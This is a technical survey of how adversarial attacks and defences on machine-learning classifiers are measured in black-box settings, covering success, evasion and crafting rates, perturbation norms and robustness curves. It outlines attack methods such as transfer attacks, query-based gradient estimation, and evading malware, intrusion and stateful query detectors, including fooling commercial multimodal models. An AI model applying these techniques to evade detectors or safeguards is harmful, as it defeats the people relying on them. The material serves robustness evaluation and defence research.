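# Metrics for adversarial attacks and defences, and how well they work in black-box settings

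## Attacks, defences and what black-box access allows

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model alters an input so that the model makes a mistake or does something its makers trained it to refuse. A defence tries to prevent or detect such attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers showed that the simple classifiers used in spam filters could be fooled. The field has since developed many metrics for attacks and defences. Most are easy to compute but also easy to misread, because each depends on what the attacker and the evaluator could see.

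The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ski" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and report the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model handle it wrongly. Work on images also requires the change to be too small to alter the right answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε.

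That condition suits images better than most other kinds of data. A malware author needs the altered program to keep doing its damage, and nobody will compare it with the original. Attackers also don't always use optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by cropping, masking or blurring an image.

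*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service correctly labelled a photograph of skiers "skiing" and "ski", and the researchers wanted it to return "dog" instead. They started with a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step towards the skiing photograph, checking at each step that "dog" was still among the labels returned. The final image looks like the skiers, and no pixel differs from the skiing photograph by more than a tenth of its range, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The researchers had neither the model's parameters nor a full list of its labels.

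That attack was targeted, meaning that it succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. If f(x) is the model's label for x, c(x) the true label and t the attacker's choice, the two goals are f(x′) = t and f(x′) ≠ c(x). Success rates for the two can differ widely. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures, making nine versions of each, one targeting each of the other nine people. They then asked four commercial models that accept images to name the person in each of the 90 pictures. The models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attackers had chosen in only 22% to 54%. A model that names nobody also counts as fooled under this definition of untargeted success.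 When there are only two labels, the only possible wrong answer is the other label, so the remaining distinction is which label is mistaken for which. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious files that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless files labelled malicious.

### Two kinds of defence

Some defences make the model harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to label them correctly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee for small enough changes. Formal verification proves that no change within the budget can flip the label, though so far it works poorly on large networks. NIST counts these three as the approaches that have held up, and all of them either reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs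 or require more computation. Purification tries to remove the alteration from an input before the model processes it. It is scored like the other three, by how often the system answers correctly, because the system still answers every input.

A detector flags suspicious inputs for the operator to reject or investigate, and leaves the model unchanged. Some detectors judge each input separately, while stateful detectors record past queries and check them for signs of a search for an adversarial example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, look for two signs: the queries resemble one another, and the model's scores for them are correlated over time, because the attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers. The second sign is meant to reduce false alarms, since a detector that relied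 on similarity alone could mistake similar but harmless inputs, such as successive frames from a surveillance camera, for an attack.

Detecting adversarial examples is probably no easier than building a model that resists them. NIST cites work showing that the two are equally difficult, and an earlier study in which two researchers bypassed ten detection methods.

### Levels of access

In a black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect the target model's parameters or gradients (which show how each small change to the input would move the output). The attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and the amount of access varies a great deal. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and sorted them along four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target before the real attempt, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's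 own data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

The most restricted attacker cannot query the model. Someone writing malware, for example, may have no way to test it on the victim's scanner first. With label-only (or hard-label) access, each query returns only the predicted label, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition tool. Top-k access adds scores for the few highest-ranked labels, as Google Cloud Vision does. Full score access gives the attacker a score for every label, which is practical when there are few labels or when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside encrypted hardware. An attacker with the model on their own machine may also have unlimited queries. Other attackers who can query the model have a query budget set by rate limits, price or the wish to avoid attention.

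These levels can be ranked fairly strictly. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) rank one source of information above another if the attacker could compute the second from the first. Scores rank above labels because the highest score gives the label. Any label-only attack therefore also works where scores are available, and in principle more feedback can never hurt. In practice, researchers have not always made use of the extra feedback. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for top-k scores, although many commercial services return them, and their own improved version of that attack mostly did worse than one that ignores scores.

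The data and models available to the attacker also matter. The data may come from the same source as the target's training data, partly overlap with them, or have nothing in common with them. There may be enough to train a decent model or only a handful of samples. An attacker with little data may still be able to download a model pretrained on data someone else collected. Suya and colleagues found almost no work on the case they consider most realistic, in which the attacker has plenty of data that only loosely resemble the target's. An example is using a large public collection of everyday photographs to attack a medical classifier.

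The term "black-box" has no settled meaning. Ilyas and colleagues use plain "black-box" for access that includes every score, and treat anything less as a further restriction. For language model testing, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes access to log-probabilities, a kind of score, as "grey-box". Two results labelled "black-box" may therefore rest on quite different access.

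### How attacks use the access

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate, a model they have full access to, to make adversarial examples, then submits them in the hope that the target also gets them wrong. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes the earliest version, in which the attacker did query the target to label some training data, then trained the surrogate on those labels. Zhang and colleagues instead downloaded several public CLIP models, which turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. They adjusted each photograph until its numbers were close to those of the chosen target image, and changed no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. An example that works on the surrogate is not guaranteed to work on the target, and the attacker finds out only by submitting it.

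Score-based attacks work on the target directly. They try to lower the margin between the correct label's score and its strongest rival's, and need to know which changes to the input lower it. Testing every pixel value separately is hopeless: for one common image size, a single estimate of the gradient would take 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues, who were after a chosen label, instead add a random pattern u to the whole image, subtract the same pattern, and compare the target label's score P in the two cases. Averaged over n patterns, this gives an estimate of the gradient:

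g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. The attacker takes a small step along g, trims the result back to within the budget, and repeats. Other attacks do without gradients. The Square Attack pastes randomly placed coloured squares onto the image and keeps those that help.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure progress until the label changes. Label-based attacks therefore tend to start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original while keeping that label. For a targeted attack, this requires at least one image of the target class, and *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent attack of this type, assumes the attacker has such reference images. Ilyas and colleagues also estimate a rough score from labels by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the label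 the attacker wants.

In their experiments on one classifier, the targeted attack succeeded less often and needed more queries as the attacker saw less of the model's output. With full scores, it succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With the label alone, it still succeeded on 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones. Hybrid attacks combine transfer with queries, for instance by first attacking a surrogate model and then querying the target only for the images that fail to transfer.

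### The attacker and the evaluator

Evaluators often have no more access to a model than an attacker does. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access through a programming interface, at the developer's discretion. Rate limits can leave them with too few queries for statistically sound results. But evaluators usually still know more than an attacker, because they chose the test inputs, know the true labels and which inputs carry an attack, and may have a full description of the defence.

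Carlini and colleagues hold that testers should assume a defence is public, because nobody can count on keeping its design secret, and must therefore build attacks against that specific defence. They consider a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence the bare minimum, and think it shows almost nothing. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks in a study of 181 models and found that attackers do better when their surrogate and the target are both defended or both undefended. Merely knowing that a defence exists therefore helps the attacker, so secrecy can help the defender. On one standard set of small images, matching surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than mismatched ones did, but the average advantage against defended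 targets was under 5 points. An operator may reasonably keep a defence secret, but an evaluator who withholds this knowledge from the attacker measures the effect of secrecy along with that of the defence.

Some metrics require information that the attacker or the system's operator lacks. Measuring the size of a change requires both the original and the altered input, which the attacker and the evaluator have but the operator does not. Accuracy under attack requires true labels for a whole test set. In the documentation of the HEART Library, a toolkit for such tests, evaluators measure accuracy on unaltered inputs first and then under attack. An attacker without query access cannot compute an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Calculating a detector's error rates requires both its decisions and knowledge of which inputs are attacks. The operator has the decisions but,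 as Lee and colleagues note of their own setting, does not know what share of the queries are attacks. The attacker knows which queries are attacks but may never learn that the detector flagged one.

### Four outcomes of a detector

An evaluator who has both can sort every input into one of four cells. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
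|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags:

TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 90 / 100 = 90%

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags:

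FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 45 / 900 = 5%

Each rate uses a single row of the table. If ten times as many harmless inputs arrived and the detector flagged the same share of them, false alarms would rise from 45 to 450, but both rates would stay the same. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, would fall sharply.

Evaluations should also state what counts as one input. Lee and colleagues report a TPR of up to 1.00 and an FPR of at most 0.06, against 0.97 and 0.42 for earlier stateful detectors, but they classify sequences of queries, and a rate per sequence gives little indication of how many single queries the detector would catch. A malware or intrusion detector is itself the target model, so its TPR also reflects the attacker's success. Each successful evasion moves a malicious file from true positive to false negative in the table, which lowers the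 TPR.

The metrics for attacks and defences measure how often the attack works, how much of the input must change, how many queries and how much computing time the attack needs, and how well the defence detects it. A method can do well on one metric and terribly on another. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues worked nine times out of ten within a tight limit on changes to the input, but it took millions of queries. Many of those queries were nearly identical, which is the pattern that a stateful detector is designed to find.

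## Success rates and crafting rates

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed, depends on which attempts the evaluator counts. For untargeted attacks on classifiers, researchers often count only the inputs that the model labels correctly before the attack:

ASR = (inputs the model labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (inputs it labels correctly before the attack)

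*SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that recognise targets in radar images, calls this formula the "fooling rate" and notes that it was originally called the "error rate". *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) follows the same rule by removing every misclassified input from the test set before the attack. The calculation requires only the true labels and the model's labels for each original and attacked input, so label-only access is enough.

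Suppose a model correctly labels 800 of the 1,000 inputs in a test set. The attack makes the model mislabel 600 of those 800, and the 200 inputs it already mislabelled stay mislabelled.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped inputs, out of those correct at the start | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Flipped inputs, out of all inputs | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| All wrong answers under attack, out of all inputs | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
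| All correct answers under attack, out of all inputs | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

Any of the first three results could appear in a paper as "the success rate".

### Choosing the denominator

The 80% figure is the misclassification rate, the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. *COPYCAT* (2019), which attacks malware detectors that classify programs as images, treats it as an indication of success. *ASP* (2018) defines the attack success rate itself as one minus the model's accuracy. This measure credits the attacker with mistakes the model makes without any attack. In the example, an attack that returned every input unaltered would score 20%.

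The inflation is worst when results from different models are compared. If one model has a clean accuracy of 95% and another has 70%, an attack that flips half of each model's correct answers produces misclassification rates of 52.5% and 65%. The second model looks much easier to attack, although the attack worked equally often on both.

Other definitions are looser still. *Classification and Identification of Frequency-Hopping Signals Based on Jacobi Salient Map*, a 2024 study of radio signals, divides successes by the total number of test samples. This could give either 60% or 80%, depending on whether a success must start from a correct label. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), an attack succeeds if the model's prediction changes at all, so a change from a wrong label to the right one counts as a success. When there are only two labels, every changed prediction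 on a misclassified input is a correction. However, an attacker who doesn't know the true labels can still compute this success rate with two queries per input.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. A single attack gives only an upper bound on it, here 20%. If the attack never corrects one of the model's mistakes, the accuracy that remains under that attack follows from the ASR:

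accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The shortcut ASR = 1 − robust accuracy therefore holds when clean accuracy is 100%. It also holds when the evaluator has removed the misclassified inputs, which makes clean accuracy 100% on those that remain. (The only other case is an attack that flips everything.)

*AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes attack success rate and robust accuracy on correctly classified images only, so the two always add up to 1. This makes robust accuracy hard to compare with clean accuracy, which is computed on all images. One model has a clean accuracy of 75.8% and a higher robust accuracy, 81.7%, under a standard gradient-based attack. As a share of all images, its robust accuracy is about 62%. The paper also describes another model's robust accuracy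 as falling from 85% to 68%. By the paper's own definition the starting point is 100%, and measured on all images the fall is from 85% to about 58%.

Averaging raises a similar problem. *SAIPAS* averages the fooling rates for each class of target, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. In the plant disease study, the attack flipped 90% of the correctly classified healthy leaves but only 14% of the leaves with cassava mosaic disease, a class that makes up 61% of the dataset. The plain mean over the five classes is 54%, which is the better guide to how the attack does on a typical class. To judge how it does on a typical image, it is better to pool all the correctly classified images, which gives about 29%, going by the class sizes and accuracies in the study.

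### Evasion rates

The evasion rate measures how often an attacker's changes get malicious inputs past a malware or intrusion detector:

evasion rate = (malicious inputs the detector flags before the change and passes after it) / (malicious inputs it flags before the change)

The detector in the earlier example flags 90 of 100 attacks. If the attacker alters those 90 and 45 get through, the evasion rate is 50%, and the detector's true positive rate drops from 90% to 45%. Dividing all missed attacks by all attacks would instead give 55%, because it includes the ten attacks that the detector had already missed before the alteration.

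An evasion is useless to the attacker if the altered program no longer runs or the altered traffic could not exist on a real network. In *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) give a negative port number as an example of impossible traffic. They compared attacks that had to follow rules keeping the traffic realistic with attacks that did not. On one dataset, the untargeted success rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses the model's gradients, was 99.3% without the rules and 42.2% with them. With the rules, the success rate of DeepFool, another gradient-based method, fell almost to zero on the same dataset.

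The paper reports the share of altered traffic that is valid as a separate metric. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, it was about 76% even with the rules in force. A defender would want to know how often the traffic is both valid and misclassified, which can't be worked out from two separate percentages. If both describe the same traffic, that share could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting an attack as successful only if the altered traffic is also valid.

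### Crafting rates

The crafting rate is the share of starting inputs for which the attack algorithm produces an adversarial example on the model it works on:

crafting rate = (starting inputs that yield an adversarial example on that model) / (starting inputs tried)

"Crafting rate" has no standard definition, and researchers who measure it tend to call it a success rate. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, for example, defines the success rate for a given number of iterations as the share of examples that are "successfully crafted". The definition should include the number of iterations because an algorithm that can run for longer will usually find more examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes the success rate of the crafting algorithm from the transferability of its examples, meaning how well they work on other models.

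If the attacker runs the algorithm on the target by sending it queries, the crafting rate is the attack success rate against the target. The two rates can differ when the attacker runs the algorithm on a surrogate. The attacker can then measure the crafting rate precisely without querying the target, but it measures success only against the surrogate, because the algorithm searched only that model for weaknesses.

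Attacks that usually fool the model they were crafted on may rarely fool other models. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares several attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier. Four of them, run with a chosen target label, succeeded in 85.4% to 99.3% of cases. The researchers then submitted 1,000 images from each attack to four other classifiers, where most of the targeted attacks had transfer rates below 0.5%.

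Even an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data would struggle to tell from a surrogate which examples will fool the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares examples made on two surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights. Excluding examples that fooled none of the target classifiers, the two surrogates gave the same result for only 27% of examples in the untargeted case and 14% in the targeted case.

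A crafting rate is still useful for checking the attack. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, so a low rate suggests a badly chosen setting or a bug in the code.

The crafting rate can also distort the success rate against the target. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 images and crafts examples that fool the surrogate from 900 of them. If the target misclassifies 90 of those 900, the attack succeeded on 10% of the crafted examples but only 9% of the starting images. If the crafting rate were 30% instead, the same 90 successes would give figures of 30% and 9%. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) divides by all the adversarial examples generated. *A Distributed Black-Box Adversarial Attack Based on Multi-Group Particle Swarm Optimization* (Suryanto, Kang and colleagues, 2020) defines success in a black-box setting as the rate at which the target misclassifies the generated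 examples. Under either definition, readers need to know whether the denominator includes failed attempts at crafting.

### An early result: 97.10% success

One of the best-known early success rates is a crafting rate. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported 97.10% success against a network that reads handwritten digits, while changing 4.02% of the input features on average. This was not a black-box attack, because the attackers had the network's architecture and weights.

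The algorithm calculates how each pixel affects the score of every digit. It picks the pair of pixels that most raises the chosen digit's score while lowering the others, sets both to full intensity, and repeats. It stops when the network returns the chosen digit or when it has altered 14.5% of the pixels, the maximum allowed. For each of 30,000 images, the researchers tried to make the network return each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The success rate, 97.1%, is the share of those attempts in which the network returned the chosen digit. The paper describes the other 2.9% as "not successfully crafted".

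The 4.02% is an average over successful attempts only, and corresponds to 32 of the 784 pixels. Including failures raises the average to 4.44%, because the algorithm used its whole allowance of changes on them. The difference is small because failures were rare. But averaging only over successes can make a weak attack look better than it is, since it may succeed only on inputs that need little change. When Papernot and colleagues darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the success rate fell to 64.7%, yet the average change for successful examples also fell, to 3.62%. *Et Tu Certifications* warns of this more generally, noting that if two attacks succeed on different inputs, averages over their successes describe different inputs.

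The researchers chose the 14.5% limit after seeing how success varied with the limit, at a point beyond which success hardly rose. Tests with human participants independently supported roughly that level. People correctly named about 90% of the digits when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits. Above that level, the figure fell to 71%. The success rate is therefore for changes that mostly leave the digit readable, though every success counts equally, whether or not a person could still read the digit.

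### Limits on queries and changes

Two attacks can have the same denominator and still define success differently. Mahmood and Rathbun, with their co-authors, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and described each definition by three yes-or-no questions. Must the model give the wrong label? Must the attack stay within a query budget? Must the change stay within a perturbation budget? They write the answers as a vector [w_c, w_q, w_ε], with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The attack success rate is then the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack meets every condition marked 1:

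- if w_c = 1, f(x′) ≠ c(x), or f(x′) = t for a targeted attack;
- if w_q = 1, the number of queries is at most q;
- if w_ε = 1, D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The survey's main example compares two score-based attacks on Inception V3. ZO-ADMM has a reported success rate of 100% (98% in the survey's results table), and the Square Attack has 92.2%, but the two rates are based on different definitions of success. ZO-ADMM's vector is [1, 0, 0], so any wrong label counts, however much the image has changed. The Square Attack's vector is [1, 0, 1], because the altered image must also stay within a fixed distance of the original. Some of ZO-ADMM's successes might fail that test, so the figures do not show which attack is better. Finding out would require running both under the same limits.

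A high success rate is easy to achieve when there is no limit on how much an attack can change an image. An attacker could replace a photograph of skiers with a photograph of a dog and count a success. Label-only attacks usually start from such a replacement image, so their success rate is close to 100% from the start. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend, in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, comparing these attacks by the size of the change and the number of queries.

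Only two of the 20 attacks in the survey have the strictest vector, [1, 1, 1]. Nine require a wrong label and a limited change but set no query budget, and six require only a wrong label. Two others, qFool and GeoDA, have the vector [0, 1, 0] because their evaluations fixed the number of queries and reported the median size of the change. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that these results don't show how many of the altered images fooled the model.

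The vectors are good at ruling out unfair comparisons, but two attacks with identical vectors may still not be comparable, because a 1 shows that a limit exists but not how tight it is. P-RGF and the Square Attack are both score-based attacks with the vector [1, 0, 1]. P-RGF had a success rate of 98.1% on Inception V3, against the Square Attack's 92.2%, but its perturbation budget was more than three times as large by the same measure of distance. The Square Attack reached 99.7% on Inception V3 when the limit applied to each pixel separately, at 0.05 of its range. Success rates also depend on the target. Under that per-pixel limit, the PPBA attack succeeded on 96.6% of images against one classifier and 67.9% against Inception V3.

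Even comparing two attacks at the same budget may not settle which is stronger. Wu, Zhou and colleagues plotted success against the size of the change for two gradient-based attacks on small colour images. The curves crossed because one attack did better at small changes and the other at large ones. Two research teams could therefore run correct experiments at different budgets and reach opposite conclusions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues propose plotting success over a stated range of budgets, using the best settings for each attack at each budget, and comparing the areas under the curves. The areas still depend on the range the evaluator chooses. If the curves cross, the curves themselves are more informative than a single score.

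### Targeted and untargeted success

The targeted version of the rate has a narrower numerator:

targeted ASR = (inputs for which f(x′) = t) / (inputs attacked)

The chosen label t is always a wrong one, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and the targeted rate can't be higher than the untargeted rate on the same altered inputs. The targeted rate is usually also lower when the attack is run separately for each goal. In *Adversarial Examples*, one iterative attack succeeded on 99.1% of images when any wrong label counted and on 85.4% when it had to produce a particular one.

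Alhussien and colleagues report a targeted rate of 96.4% and an untargeted rate of 95.2% for DeepFool on one of their datasets, but they measured the two rates on different traffic. The targeted test used 1,121 altered malicious flows that the attacker wanted to pass as harmless. The untargeted test used 2,000 altered flows, including harmless ones that the attacker wanted the detector to flag. With only two labels, the targeted rate is an evasion rate, while the untargeted rate combines evasions with false alarms. The higher targeted rate is therefore not evidence that targeted attacks are easier.

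With more than two labels, the choice of target can affect both an attack's success rate and how large an improvement looks. Papernot and colleagues tried every wrong digit and found 1 and 7 hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. An evaluator who tested only the easy digits would have reported a higher rate for the same attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) gives separate results for randomly chosen targets and for the label the model considers least likely, which is the hardest case. It proposes adding a fine-tuning step to existing attacks. With random targets, this raised the success of one simple attack on an unseen model from 11.3% to 50.3%, and the improvement was more marked with the least likely targets.

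### Sampling error

A success rate from a test set is an estimate of how the attack would do on other inputs of the same kind. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 independently chosen inputs, the estimated rate p is 90%, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

For 90 successes in 100 attempts, the simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 84% to 96%. This approximation is poor when rates are close to 0% or 100%, as success rates often are. For 100 successes in 100 attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 successes in 100, and from 96.3% to 100% for 100 in 100.

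A difference between 90% and 95% on separate samples of 100 could easily be due to chance. The margin around 90% shrinks to about two percentage points with 1,000 inputs and to 0.6 with 10,000. The n in the formula is the denominator of the rate, so it is 800, not 1,000, in the example at the start of this section.

Published improvements are often about as small as these margins. On one of the models in the plant disease study, a new way of placing a single patch lowered robust accuracy to 68.0%, compared with 69.7% for an existing method. That model correctly classified about 3,640 of the study's 4,280 test images, so each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points. Because both attacks ran on the same images, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting the images on which only one attack succeeded and checking whether either attack succeeded alone on clearly more of them.

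All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent. Papernot and colleagues made their 270,000 attempts from 30,000 images, nine from each, and an image that is easy to turn into one digit may be easy to turn into others. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues made their 90 altered photographs from pictures of only ten public figures. Treating those 90 as independent would give too narrow an interval, because the results depend heavily on which ten people the researchers picked. A safer method is to resample people or starting images, keeping all the versions of each together, and measure how much the success rate varies.

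## Perturbation rate and other measures of change

An attack's success rate depends on how much the attacker may change the input, so evaluators need to measure the change as well. The perturbation rate is the share of an input's features (pixels, words, traffic fields) that the attack changes:

perturbation rate = (features changed) / (features in the input)

The 4.02% that Papernot and colleagues reported for handwritten digits is a perturbation rate. It measures the share of pixels an attack changes but not how much each one changes. A pixel that goes from black to white counts the same as one that gets slightly lighter.

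### The four common norms

Most research on images measures change with a norm, which turns a list of differences into a single number. If δ = x′ − x is that list, with one entry δᵢ for each feature, the usual norms are:

- L0, the number of entries that are not zero (the perturbation rate is L0 divided by the number of features);
- L1 = Σ|δᵢ|, the total change;
- L2 = √(Σδᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input;
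- L∞ = max|δᵢ|, the largest change to any one feature.

Suppose an input has ten features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Change A raises one feature by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.1, so its L2 is √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. Change B moves all ten features by 0.3, and change C moves all ten by 0.1.

| Change | Perturbation rate | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
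| B | 100% | 10 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| C | 100% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same L∞, although B alters five times as many features. A and C have the same L2, although nearly all of A's change is in one feature and C's is spread thinly. A budget of L∞ ≤ 0.1 would allow only C, and a budget of L0 ≤ 2 would allow only A.

L0 also depends on what counts as a feature. A 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If an attack changes only the red value of every pixel, its perturbation rate is 100% counted in pixels and 33% counted in colour values. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, define L0 as the number of altered pixels but report values of up to 3,072 for images of this size, so they must be counting colour values.

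One of their examples has an L0 of 3,072 even though it comes from the attack of Papernot and colleagues, which alters a few features at a time. Its L1 is only 3.0, an average of about 0.001 per colour value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store (about 0.004). Most of the changes would therefore vanish when the attacker saved the image. Evaluators can avoid this problem by rounding the altered image to storable values before computing L0.

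The other norms need a common scale, which pixels have and most tabular data lacks. A record of network traffic may contain a duration in seconds next to a byte count in the millions. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) divides each change δᵢ by the range Rᵢ of its feature and takes the largest result, max|δᵢ/Rᵢ|. Its attack limits this to 1/30 and then tries to alter as few features as possible. A budget that is modest for one kind of data can be huge for another. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) puts traffic features on a logarithmic scale, where a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.9 and a budget of 0.5 by about 5.

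### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

There are two ways to take the size of the change into account when scoring an attack, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) describe both in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. In the first, the evaluator fixes a budget and reports the success rate. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise J(x′, c(x)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change that works, and the evaluator reports the mean or median size of that change over the test inputs:

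minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ c(x)

Either kind of result can be converted into the other. To score a smallest-change attack at a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues count every result that exceeds the budget as a failure. To get a smallest change from a fixed-budget attack, they run it at different budgets and narrow down the lowest one at which it succeeds.

Attackers can rarely solve either problem exactly, so the smallest change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest that exists. The gap can be large in a black-box setting. Dong and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise inside the model. The smallest changes found by NES, the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues, had a median of 0.293 of the pixel range, compared with 0.018 for a gradient-based attack on the same model. The noise probably spoiled NES's estimates of the gradient. A tester who had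 only NES would have overestimated the necessary change by a factor of about 16.

Failed attempts can also distort the mean change, because they give no value to include in it. Suppose four of ten images need a change of at least 0.01 and the other six need at least 0.05. An attack that succeeds on all ten with these changes has a mean of 0.034. A second attack fails on the six harder images, so its success rate is only 40%, but its mean over its successes is 0.01, which makes it look more than three times as good as the first.

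Counting each failure as an infinitely large change solves this. The mean is then infinite, but the median is finite as long as more than half of the attempts succeed. In the example, the first attack has a median of 0.05 and the second has no finite median. If images that the model already mislabels count as needing no change, the median is also the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. One of the adversarially trained models that Dong and colleagues tested had a median of 0.030 under a gradient-based attack, and an accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 0.031.

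In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) ran DeepFool against seven image classifiers. LeNet, an old and simple network, looked the easiest to fool by average change but the hardest by success rate. Its adversarial images had a mean L2 of 132, compared with 258 to 613 for the other six. But DeepFool succeeded on only 31% of images against LeNet, and on 51% to 87% against the others.

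Success rates can leave out hard inputs too. In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026), one attack succeeded on 87.72% of attempts, and on 97.24% once the researchers excluded samples that it could not improve. Only the lower figure estimates how often an attacker with a given piece of malware would succeed.

### Robustness curves

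A robustness curve plots a model's accuracy under attack, or the attack's success rate, against the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues drew these curves for 15 attacks and 16 models, and also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries the attack uses. They found that the ranking of the models can change with the attack's settings. For example, under gradient-based attacks, a model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, was more accurate than one trained with PGD-AT, another form, at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The researchers found similar reversals in many other comparisons and concluded that a single configuration can't establish that one defence is better than another.

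How much a reversal matters depends on the budget at which it happens. Both models were trained on changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the second budget is almost five times that. Someone who cares only about changes of 0.031 could still choose TRADES on this evidence. The curve is most useful when the attacker's budget is unknown, as it usually is outside image research.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) takes the area under the success curve, the score that Wu, Zhou and colleagues propose for comparing attacks, and divides it by the width of the range of budgets:

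average success = [1 / (εₘ − ε₁)] · Σ ½(yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)(εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

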